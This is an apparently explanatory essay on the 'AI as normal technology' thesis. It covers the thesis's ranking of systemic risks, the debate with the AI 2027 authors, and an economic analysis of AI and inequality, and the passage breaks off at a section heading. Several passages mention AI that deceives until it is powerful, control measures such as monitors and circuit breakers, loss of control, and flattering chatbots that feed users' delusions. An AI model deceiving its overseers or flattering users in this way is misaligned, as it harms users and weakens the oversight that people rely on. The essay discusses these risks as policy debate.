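# The systemic AI risks ranked highest by proponents of AI as normal technology, and the case for each

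## What the normal-technology view is, and why it puts systemic risks first

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence is a general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, and that people and institutions will absorb it slowly and can keep it under control. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named the view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

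People who hold the opposing view expect superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities across the board, perhaps within years, and see losing control of it as the main danger. The AI Futures Project, a research group, published a scenario of this kind, *AI 2027*, two weeks before the essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call the timing a coincidence, but commentators have often treated the two texts as a pair.

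Narayanan and Kapoor present their essay as a statement of a worldview and do not try to answer every counterargument. They mean it as a description of AI today, a forecast, and advice on how to treat the technology. The forecast is their idea of the median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it. They leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics.

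### From invention to diffusion

The case for slow change depends on separating four stages that are often grouped together as "AI progress". Narayanan and Kapoor use *invention* to mean developing new methods, such as large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT. *Innovation* means using those methods to make products. *Adoption* is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a product, and *diffusion* is the social process through which adoption spreads, which can require firms to reorganize and norms and laws to change. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage: the language model, an AI code editor, individuals making simple apps with AI, and, as society adapts, extreme personalization.

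Each stage has its own speed limit. Electric dynamos took nearly forty years to show up in productivity statistics after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned whole buildings around the production line. More recently, Epic, which makes medical-records software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already begun to treat. Failures like this make institutions cautious. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed about fifty uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, and found that most still used decades-old statistical techniques.

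For generative AI, they rely on a US survey from August 2024, which found that 40 percent of adults used the technology but that this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The figures are more than two years old, and change has been fastest close to the authors' own field. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning, granted that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, and that people in those fields were having to adapt first.

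The word "normal" has misled many readers. Narayanan told the same audience that it does not mean AI is like hammers and toothbrushes, and he compared AI's scale to that of the Industrial Revolution. In the guide, the two authors say that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the title, but it would not have conveyed their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception to history. They also stress that the social effects of a powerful technology are hard to predict. Few observers foresaw the spread of AI companions, or the cases of "AI psychosis", in which chatbots that flatter and agree seem to feed a user's delusions. They argue that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing fast, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the thesis.

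### The eleven risks on the list

Narayanan and Kapoor sort the dangers of AI into five types: accidents; arms races, in which competitors neglect safety to get ahead; misuse; misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user; and risks that are systemic without being catastrophic. Systemic risks, as they define them, are large in scale and reach beyond the immediate effects of any particular AI system. They get four paragraphs in an essay of some 15,000 words. The list runs:

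- entrenched bias and discrimination
- massive job losses in particular occupations
- worse labour conditions
- rising inequality
- concentrated power
- eroded social trust
- a polluted information ecosystem
- a declining free press
- democratic backsliding
- mass surveillance
- support for authoritarian rule

The list is open-ended, and no entry has its own supporting evidence. The surrounding passage cites a history of technology and prosperity by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, and a paper by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh on existential risks that build up gradually.

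Narayanan and Kapoor say in a single sentence that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, systemic risks would matter much more than catastrophic ones. That puts the whole class above mass-casualty misuse and AI takeover. They don't rank the risks within it, though inequality is the one they mention most readily. In the introduction they use it as the example of what earlier technologies did in capitalist societies, and in the policy section they describe profit-seeking that magnifies inequality as the most common way people turn AI to their own ends. They also call concentrated power a bigger problem than AI accidents.

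Algorithmic monoculture, in which many institutions rely on the same model or on models with the same parts, is not on the list. The founding essay uses the word "monoculture" once, in an argument against nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a vulnerability in a widely shared model exposes every application that uses it, as with the worms that targeted Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. In their discussion of accidents, they also imagine one AI agent controlling almost every consumer device and causing a catastrophic loss of data when it misbehaves. Both passages concern security and breakdown. Scholars who write about monoculture also worry that employers or lenders who share a model will all reject the same people, which the essay does not discuss.

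"Systemic risk" has two other established meanings, which can cause confusion. In finance, it is the danger that trouble at one bank or in one market spreads until the financial system can no longer serve the wider economy. Contagion is central to this meaning. Most of the risks on Narayanan and Kapoor's list would not qualify, because problems such as inequality or distrust can grow without any failure or chain reaction. A flaw in a model that thousands of firms share comes much closer to the financial meaning.

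The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the term "systemic risk" for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act defines it as a risk that is specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities", can spread at scale, and has a significant effect on the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The code of practice that accompanies the Act singles out weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A European regulator who talks about systemic risk may therefore mean the dangers that Narayanan and Kapoor class as catastrophic and rank lower.

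### The argument for the ranking

Narayanan and Kapoor do not number the steps of their argument, but it has five premises, some of them from earlier parts of the essay:

1. AI does good or harm when people deploy it. Building a more capable model does neither by itself.
2. People and organizations stay in control of AI as it spreads.
3. Catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk, in the sense that research may yet show the true risk to be zero.
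4. Systemic harms need only people and organizations that use AI for their own interests, because AI then amplifies instabilities that society already has.
5. Earlier transformative technologies caused disruption of this kind.

They conclude that systemic risks matter far more than catastrophic ones if AI is normal technology.

The thesis, as the guide restates it, centers on the importance of deployment. A long causal chain runs from a new capability to its effect on society, which gives individuals, firms and governments many chances to intervene. Critics answer that some of the most important users of AI are at the very start of that chain. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the founding essay, points out that AI companies are lightly regulated, expert at using their own products and eager to use them for AI research. The project expects this to set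 off recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It also argues that the boldest users, not the most careful, will set the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor read the medical evidence differently. They note that a majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. The two surveys measured different things, so neither does much to settle the disagreement.

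On self-improvement, they reply that better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the system, such as regulation or the need for real-world data. Yet in November 2025 they and the *AI 2027* team published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which agrees that rapid capability gains in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. This is consistent with the premise if a laboratory's internal use of AI counts as deployment, but then the long chain with its many points of intervention is reduced to a single company.

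Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can stay in control of AI because humans have always extended their powers with tools, and AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI. Control is then an ordinary engineering task, and a human need not approve every action. Auditors can test a system before release, monitors can watch it in use, circuit breakers can halt it when it crosses a safety threshold, and the cybersecurity rule of "least privilege" limits it to the access its task requires. Market forces also help, they argue, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, had the best safety outcomes of the four companies they compare, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and was heading for closure.

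Proponents of the normal-technology view themselves offer social media as a counterexample to the claim that markets and regulators will keep AI in check. Recommendation algorithms are a kind of AI, and many people blame them for social ills, but it is hard to trace a given harm to a given feed. Companies had little reason to change, and regulators moved slowly. The example also indirectly supports ranking systemic risks first, because markets and regulators tend to miss diffuse harm.

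Writers at the AI Futures Project accept that control works for AI systems near human level but deny that it will work for systems far beyond it. They contrast ordinary cybersecurity, which keeps out common criminals, with defence against a national intelligence service, where you have to ask whether your own staff are loyal. A critic in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects to comparing AI with AI-assisted people, because any improvement in the AI counts for the human side by definition. Chess players once took comfort in human-computer teams, but by about 2013 the human added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute computers' advantage in chess to speed, and predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events. The critic lists that prediction among those that events have already proved wrong or soon will.

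They have since agreed, in the Asterisk statement, that alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, remains unsolved. They also agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems. They take this as a reason to build controls that don't depend on alignment, but their co-signatories expect such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

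In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when there is epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, about whether the true risk is zero. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war is not a speculative risk, because the uncertainty about it is stochastic. An analyst who puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 percent is uncertain mostly because the future is still open, and more observation will probably not resolve that.

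Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same category as the asteroid. In the classic story, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. They argue that such a system would have failed long before anyone gave it power, because a robot that steals paperclips or ignores traffic laws on an errand gets shut down and redesigned. A more sophisticated worry is that a system might behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. They regard such deception as an important but tractable engineering problem, and note that safety evaluations already test for it.

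Writers at the AI Futures Project call the distinction incoherent. They argue that someone with perfect foreknowledge would also put the chance of nuclear war at either 0 or 100 percent, and that ordinary forecasters disagree widely about it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. The writers add that even a coherent distinction would not justify inaction, and they recall people who dismissed the coronavirus in early 2020 because a pandemic still required unproven assumptions. This second objection is harder to answer, and the asteroid example supports it. The risk from YR4 was speculative by definition, and astronomers were right to keep tracking it until they knew whether it would hit.

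Narayanan and Kapoor would agree about the tracking, since they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right, but they object to restricting AI on the basis of probability estimates. People in AI safety usually weigh an outcome by multiplying its utility by its probability, so an outcome with utility U and a 10 percent probability counts as 0.1 × U, and a modest chance of extinction can outweigh almost anything else. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody has a grounded probability to use. Car insurers can count past accidents and poker players have an exact model of the game, but neither kind of evidence exists for AI catastrophe. Without probabilities, though, "far more important" is also a judgement about where attention belongs rather than the result of a calculation.

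The claim that self-interest alone can cause systemic harms has drawn little direct criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their concern "is simply about the current path of capitalism", with AI as an amplifier. Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, comes closest to disputing this in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). She draws on the historian David Noble's account of how corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation from the start. If the same is true of AI, it is not a neutral amplifier, and calling it normal hides the power that shaped it. The claim is also in tension with the rest of the normal-technology view, because slow adoption should slow systemic harms too and give institutions time to respond.

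The historical premise partly answers this, since the Industrial Revolution took generations and still brought crowded cities, harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality, and with them the rise of socialism. Critics object that AI is a different kind of technology. *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), an article in Prospect magazine, calls AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. The critic in *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that every earlier technology complemented human thought while AI emulates it, and that a long record of failed predictions of upheaval cannot prove that none will ever come true. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that AI differs from past technologies, but hold that established patterns should be the default until someone produces specific evidence against them. The dispute matters more for how the harms are ranked than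 for the harms themselves. The same critic thinks that a world in which AI replaces most human labour would be a disaster for developing countries even in the best case.

The argument is weaker on catastrophic misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor call only misalignment "speculative", and they call the risk of bioweapons real. Slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, as they acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), because an attacker need not reorganize a company to do harm. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of the labour market in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) but thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action.

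They argue that the risk of misuse depends on the balance between attackers and defenders. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have been better than any unaided human at finding software flaws, yet these became core tools of defence. They propose countering AI-designed pathogens with checks at later stages, such as better screening of synthetic biology orders. They concede that AI might upset the balance again, and that poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. Their low ranking of catastrophic misuse therefore depends on investment in defence, which they say governments have largely failed to make.

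### The condition on the conclusion

The ranking holds only if AI is normal technology. In the Asterisk statement, Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, act alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything humans do faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. The three *AI 2027* signatories gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect strong AGI soon, because they think it would have to learn through long contact with the real world and cannot emerge from a laboratory.

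Both sides agreed that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That forecast already looks doubtful. *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that in 2026 one of OpenAI's models disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. The result is evidence that both sides underestimated how fast capabilities would grow, but it provides little evidence about how fast society will change, which is what the thesis is about.

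Their language about self-improvement has shifted. In 2025 they wrote in the guide that they rarely discussed it because they thought it would not lead to superintelligence. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it, and added that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about the thesis as a whole. By July 2026 Narayanan was calling the framework correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs.

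In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor founded the non-profit Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL) with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put measuring progress towards self-improvement first on STABL's research agenda. This fits the definition of a speculative risk as one that research can resolve. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier AI agents had produced. The evidence is still thin. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, list an August 2026 essay on whether agents can do open-ended AI research, and its subtitle includes the phrase "early evidence from two case studies".

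### Resilience and the choice of remedy

How the risks are ranked matters for policy because the remedies conflict. Requiring licences for powerful models, or banning open models that anyone can download, might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also leave fewer companies in the market and so concentrate power further. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of nonproliferation and put resilience at the centre of AI policy.

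Resilience is the capacity of a society to absorb harm and keep working. Narayanan and Kapoor take the idea from Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who compared four ways of governing a new technology: risk analysis and precaution, which come before the harm, and liability and resilience, which come after it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's version, much of the work happens in advance, so that the damage is smaller when something goes wrong. They propose protecting the free press and fair labour markets, building technical expertise in government, setting up early-warning systems, and giving whistleblowers legal protection. They also want more competition, including through open models, and several regulators instead of one. They admit that these last measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend them cautiously.

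In 2025, proponents of the normal-technology view recommended resilience mainly against catastrophes. The guide corrects this by extending the recommendation to more diffuse risks. The STABL announcement goes further, calling resilience the most neglected defence and saying it "must become central". For systemic harms, the founding essay proposes a few concrete measures, including stronger safety nets, compensation for people who lose out to automation, and taxes on AI companies to fund journalism and the arts.

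The legal scholar Paul Ohm finds this too mild. In a June 2026 review of Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, he agrees with them on superintelligence but thinks they rely too heavily on resilience and say too little about how AI will strengthen companies that already have too much power. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more competition, so part of the disagreement is over degree. But in their answer to Thompson, they say one advantage of resilience is that it imposes no costs on AI companies, while Ohm sees the small group of investors who will profit from AI as the root of the problem.

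## How AI could widen inequality

Economic inequality is a gap in what people earn or own. AI could widen four such gaps:

- between better-paid and worse-paid workers
- between labour income, which people earn by working, and capital income, which they earn by owning companies, property or machines
- in wealth, meaning what people own after debts
- between rich and poor countries

One of these gaps can narrow while another widens. If AI halved the pay of radiologists, who earn far more than most hospital staff, the wage gap would narrow. If the hospital's owners kept the savings, income would also shift from labour to capital. That shift usually widens the wealth gap, because a small minority of households owns most company shares.

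Inequality is also distinct from unemployment. A recession can put millions out of work without raising inequality, because it also cuts profits and top salaries. In the United States after the late 1970s, inequality rose even though most workers in the middle and at the bottom of the wage distribution still had jobs. In *Technology and inequality in the past and the future*, a lecture for the United Nations University, Acemoglu (2023) describes rapid wage growth at the top while real earnings in the middle and at the bottom stagnated or fell.

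### Private profits and public costs

Arvind Narayanan gave his clearest account of how AI feeds inequality in *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI, with Arvind Narayanan*, an interview on the podcast Capitalisn't. He said that companies often take the profits from AI while other people bear the costs, a pattern he called "privatized profits and externalized costs". His main example was schools, where teachers had to rework their tests and curricula within a year or even a few months after AI companies released chatbots to the public.

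The example shows companies shifting a burden onto others, but extra work for teachers widens inequality only if they are poorer than the people who profit. That is likely, but the example doesn't show it. Another of Narayanan's cases makes the link more directly. Around 2018, vendors were selling software that they said could judge job applicants from their body language and facial expressions in a 30-second video. Narayanan called it an elaborate random-number generator, but employers bought it because it gave them a seemingly objective way to cut a thousand applications down to twenty. He said they used it for customer service and technical support jobs and never for highly paid ones, so its errors fell on people who were already near the bottom of the wage scale.

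The other part of the mechanism is that workers in some occupations lose bargaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor say less about this. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they mention substantial job losses among copywriters and translators but don't discuss how those losses affect the pay of those who remain. They come closest when discussing publishers, who cannot bargain collectively and so have signed deals with AI companies that the two consider exploitative. Freelance translators are in a similar position but have even less leverage.

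### How automation shifts income from workers to owners

The labour economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks that either people or capital (machines and software) can do. Making a shirt, for example, involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales.

When a firm automates a task, the people who did it lose that work (the *displacement effect*). Production also becomes cheaper, so output grows and the firm needs more people for the tasks it hasn't automated (the *productivity effect*). Some technologies also create new tasks that people do better than machines, as computers did with app development and database design. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the *reinstatement effect* because it brings workers back into production.

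The total that employers pay their workers is the wage bill:

wage bill = value added × labour share

Value added is what a firm's output is worth after subtracting the materials and services it bought. Automation on its own always lowers the labour share in the industry that adopts it. The wage bill can still rise, but only if value added grows enough to compensate. The full formula for the labour share is:

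labour share = 1 / [1 + ((1 − Γ) / Γ) × ((A_L / W) × (R / A_K))^(1 − σ)]

Γ (gamma) is the share of tasks that people do, adjusted for productivity. W is the wage, R is the cost of renting capital, and A_L and A_K are the productivity of labour and capital respectively. The exponent contains σ (sigma), which measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When σ equals 1, wages and capital costs drop out of the formula and the labour share is simply Γ. Acemoglu and Restrepo use an estimate of 0.8, which is close to 1, so the division of tasks matters more than prices.

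In an imaginary insurance office, σ is 1 and the work consists of ten equally important tasks. People do six and software does four. The office's value added is 100, so workers receive 60 and owners 40. The office then automates one more task.

| Scenario | Value added | Labour share | Wage bill | Capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Automation with a large productivity gain | 130 | 50% | 65 | 65 |
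| Automation with a small productivity gain | 110 | 50% | 55 | 55 |
| Small gain, plus a new task for people in place of an old automated one | 115 | 60% | 69 | 46 |

With a large productivity gain, workers as a group earn 8 percent more than before and the owners earn 63 percent more, so the labour share falls even though output and the wage bill both rise. With a small gain, workers earn less than before. Automation would have to raise value added by at least 20 percent to keep the wage bill from falling below 60.

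Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that "so-so" technologies, which bring only small productivity gains, threaten workers more than brilliant ones do. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced human agents but is considered poor by most people. So-so automation fits the normal-technology view well because it requires only a system slightly cheaper than the person it replaces, not a leap in capabilities.

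American agriculture shows how the effects can balance. Horse-drawn reapers and harvesters cut labour's share of farm income from 33 to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870. But total demand for labour rose because activity moved to industry, which paid out more of its income in wages. New factory and clerical jobs also raised labour's share of industrial income from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890, adding to that demand.

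Acemoglu and Restrepo find a similar balance in the United States from 1947 to 1987. Displacement lowered labour demand by 0.48 percent a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, displacement sped up to 0.7 percent a year while reinstatement slowed to 0.35 percent. Productivity growth also slowed, and growth in the wage bill per person fell from 2.5 to 1.33 percent a year.

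These estimates are indirect. Acemoglu and Restrepo look for changes in an industry's labour share that wages and capital costs can't explain, and count falls as displacement and rises as reinstatement. The method assumes competitive markets, so if employers used growing power over their workers to hold down pay, the resulting fall in the labour share would be wrongly attributed to automation.

Narayanan and Kapoor in effect assume a strong reinstatement effect. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI systems and specifying what they should do, much as factory workers came to monitor and program machines. They quote the sociologist Karen Levy on truck drivers, who also inspect their vehicles, guard and secure freight, make repairs and deal with customers. Drivers would still have this work after software took over highway driving, but it might not support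 as many of them at the same pay.

The task model also gives one reason to worry about poor countries. Automation saves little where wages are low, so Acemoglu and Restrepo expect it to raise productivity less there and possibly reduce demand for labour. They use this to explain why automation seems to have gone better in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where ageing made workers scarce, than in the United States. The same reasoning applies more strongly to countries where labour is abundant and cheap. Narayanan and Kapoor instead cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries differ greatly in how well they can spread a new technology through their economies, with large effects on growth. On that account, poor countries could fall behind because they adopt too little AI.

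### Acemoglu's ten-year forecast

Acemoglu used the task model in 2024 to forecast AI's effect on the American economy over ten years. The journal version is Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It relies on Hulten's theorem, a result in economics that makes it possible to add up small improvements across an economy:

productivity gain = share of GDP from the tasks AI affects × average cost saving in those tasks

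Acemoglu started from an estimate that about 20 percent of tasks were exposed to AI, and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of these within ten years. That comes to 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early experiments suggested a saving of about 27 percent on labour costs. Since labour is only part of the cost of a task, the total saving was about 14.4 percent:

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

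Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.66 percent in total over a decade. He thought even this might be too high, because the experiments he relied on covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

He predicted that AI would widen the gap between capital and labour income. He expected it to widen wage gaps less than earlier automation had, because AI affects demographic groups more evenly, but he found no sign that it would narrow them. The forecast therefore supports the proponents' claim that AI could widen inequality, but it gives little reason to expect a large increase. AI that affects under 5 percent of tasks can't move much income from workers to owners, however unevenly the gains are shared.

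The calculation's weak point is its inputs, which are based on AI models from 2023 and earlier. If firms automated every exposed task and saved twice as much on each, the same formula would give a gain of 5.7 percent, though Hulten's theorem becomes less reliable as changes get larger. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the calculation leaves out the most important channels, above all AI's use in research, which could double the rate of productivity growth. Faster growth would strengthen the productivity effect and so help wages, but owners could still receive most of the gains.

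### The dispute over Engels' pause

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical precedent is the Industrial Revolution. Economic historians call the slow wage growth of its early decades "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. The term comes from Allen's *Engels’ pause* (2009). In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019), Allen reports that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, or roughly 0.6 percent a year, while real wages rose by only 12 percent, or roughly 0.2 percent a year.

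Allen argues that the new technology increased the demand for capital. The profit rate doubled, and profits took a larger share of national income at the expense of workers and landowners. Those profits also paid for the investment that industry needed. After the middle of the century, there was enough capital for the new technology, and wages began to grow in line with productivity.

Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, disputes part of this. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, used newer data and found that labour's share of national income had changed little. The disagreement depends on what "real wage" means. Labour's share is the total paid in wages divided by the value of output, which can also be written as:

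labour share = (wage / price of output) ÷ output per worker

The first term is the *product wage*, which measures pay against the prices of what workers make. A worker's standard of living depends on the *consumption wage*, which measures pay against the prices of what they buy. If bread and rent become more expensive relative to cloth, a weaver's pay can keep up with the value of the cloth and still buy hardly any more bread. Crafts found that product wages grew at about the same rate as productivity, while consumption wages lagged behind. Modest productivity growth also held back both. Crafts concludes that economists who want an example of labour-saving technology seriously damaging labour's share "must look elsewhere".

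In both accounts, British workers lived through decades of growth that did little for their living standards, which is enough to support Narayanan and Kapoor's general point about disruption. But this doesn't establish that a transformative technology shifts income from labour to capital, because Crafts' figures show almost no shift.

The way the pause ended is not very reassuring either. In Allen's account, wages recovered because investment caught up, which took until the middle of the century. Investment in AI might not have the same effect, since new capital raises wages when it makes workers more useful, and money invested in AI may go towards automating more tasks. In his lecture, Acemoglu attributes the shared growth of the three decades after the Second World War to new tasks, which kept up demand for labour, and to minimum wages, collective bargaining and worker protections, which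 made firms pass on some of their gains. He thinks neither the new tasks nor these institutions would have worked alone. Without new tasks, he argues, higher minimum wages and stronger unions would have given firms another reason to automate.

### Could AI help weaker workers most?

In theory, AI could also narrow wage gaps. An AI system trained on experts' work can pass some of their knowledge to beginners, who have more to gain from it than veterans do. If the least productive workers in an occupation improve most, their pay should move closer to that of the most productive.

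Acemoglu's forecasting paper argues that AI can increase inequality even if it makes low-skilled workers more productive at some tasks, if it creates no new tasks for them. Suppose AI lets call-centre agents handle twice as many calls. If the number of calls stays the same, the company needs half as many agents, and those it lays off compete for other low-paid work. The remaining agents may be more equal among themselves but worse off compared with everyone else.

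Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that automation's effect on pay depends on which parts of a job it removes. When software takes over the routine parts, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people can do it and their pay rises. When it takes over the expert parts, more people qualify and pay falls. Satellite navigation did something like this to taxi driving. Newcomers no longer needed to know the streets, and experienced drivers lost their advantage. Autor and Thompson stress that it is very hard to predict which occupations will do well.

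### Whether the case can rest on who gains

Narayanan's view of the labour market seems to conflict with his worries about inequality. In the Capitalisn't interview, he rejected the idea that AI will wipe out professions such as law. He recalled a newspaper article from more than fifteen years earlier that predicted software would reduce the number of lawyers, but the number had since risen a lot. When legal work becomes cheaper, people file more lawsuits. Economists call demand *elastic* when the quantity people buy rises by a larger proportion than the price falls. Narayanan also expects full automation to be the exception, because a person working with AI will usually do better than AI alone. A Carnegie Endowment review of the debate places him and Kapoor among "the patient", who expect AI to displace and complement workers gradually over several decades.

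The elasticity argument is sound but limited. Suppose AI halves both the hours a legal case takes and its price. If clients then bring three times as many cases, lawyers work 50 percent more hours in total. If clients bring only 40 percent more cases, total hours fall by 30 percent.

But demand doesn't stay elastic forever. *AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) found that manufacturing employment grew for over a century alongside rapid technological change because demand was highly elastic at first, but that technology has sharply reduced manufacturing jobs in recent decades. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* argues that the number of tasks in a job also matters. It recommends much more concern about trucking and warehousing, where it sees a particular risk of displacement, though Levy's long list of truck drivers' tasks is hard to reconcile with that view of trucking.

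So the proponents have to base their case on who gets the gains from AI, because they can't base it on mass unemployment and don't try to. They could make that case in three ways.

Elastic demand helps workers only if the price falls. A law firm that halves its costs but doesn't lower its fees will attract no extra clients. It will need half the hours of work, and its partners will keep the savings. Competition would normally force fees down, so this outcome depends on the market power of firms and of the AI companies that supply them.

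Pay can also lag behind output when employers have power over wages. A worker with few other offers may produce $40 of value an hour with AI instead of $30, and still earn $20. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger labour protections, argues that technology is largely neutral in models in which employers have such power, and that the real problem is the imbalance of power. It therefore recommends broad measures to strengthen workers' leverage rather than policies aimed specifically at AI.

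The third way is the most useful to Narayanan and Kapoor because it is compatible with everything they say about jobs. If firms still need people in nearly every process, workers as a group should keep some bargaining power. But an individual worker loses bargaining power once AI makes it easy for someone else to do the same job. A translator who corrects machine output competes with everyone else who can do that, a larger group than those who could translate the text from scratch. Employment in the occupation could even grow while pay falls. This follows from Autor and Thompson's framework and doesn't require full automation or weak demand.

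Very capable AI could weaken the case. In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that automation can be good for workers if it vastly outperforms them, because prices then fall steeply and the tasks that still need people become bottlenecks. This is the reverse of so-so automation, so the modest, gradual AI that Narayanan and Kapoor expect may be worse for wages than a more dramatic kind.

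The existing distribution of wealth also affects who gains from AI. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that AI would probably have done limited damage in the America of the 1950s and 1960s, which had progressive taxes and strong antitrust enforcement. He expects more harm today because wealth is more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. His view is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI as an amplifier. If he is right, the inequality they fear depends heavily on taxes, labour law and competition policy, so countries that adopt the same AI systems could see quite different results.

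## What wages, jobs and national differences show so far

In the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI has had little visible effect on total employment or on the pay of people who already have jobs, but young office workers have found it harder to get hired, and AI-related shares have boomed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues of the Federal Reserve Board call the effects on the labour market "small and somewhat mixed". They also think the recent pickup in American productivity probably has causes older than generative AI.

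### Missing office jobs

The newest estimate comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit that aims to help American workers adapt to AI. As Irwin and Brown (2026) explain in *1m+ missing jobs*, the researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend to the present, which would give the United States about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. It has about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million or 4.5 percent. Since April 2023, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

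The evidence for a link to AI is weaker. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021 to 2026 average, while across the whole economy it hardly changed. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may also have contributed. The end of the hiring spree can't explain everything, because shedding surplus staff should return employment to its old trend, not push it well below. Higher interest rates are a more plausible alternative explanation. The comparison also depends on the choice of trend, and white-collar work might have grown more slowly after 2019 even without AI.

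RAISE US has a stake in the subject. It launched in June with more than $500 million for education and training, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

Fewer office jobs needn't mean more inequality, since office workers tend to earn more than average. *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (Guastella, 2026) discusses an earlier Burning Glass analysis, which found that the unemployment gap between people with and without college degrees had shrunk. If AI is part of the reason, it has so far narrowed that gap, though partly by making it harder for graduates to find work.

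### Young workers in American payroll data

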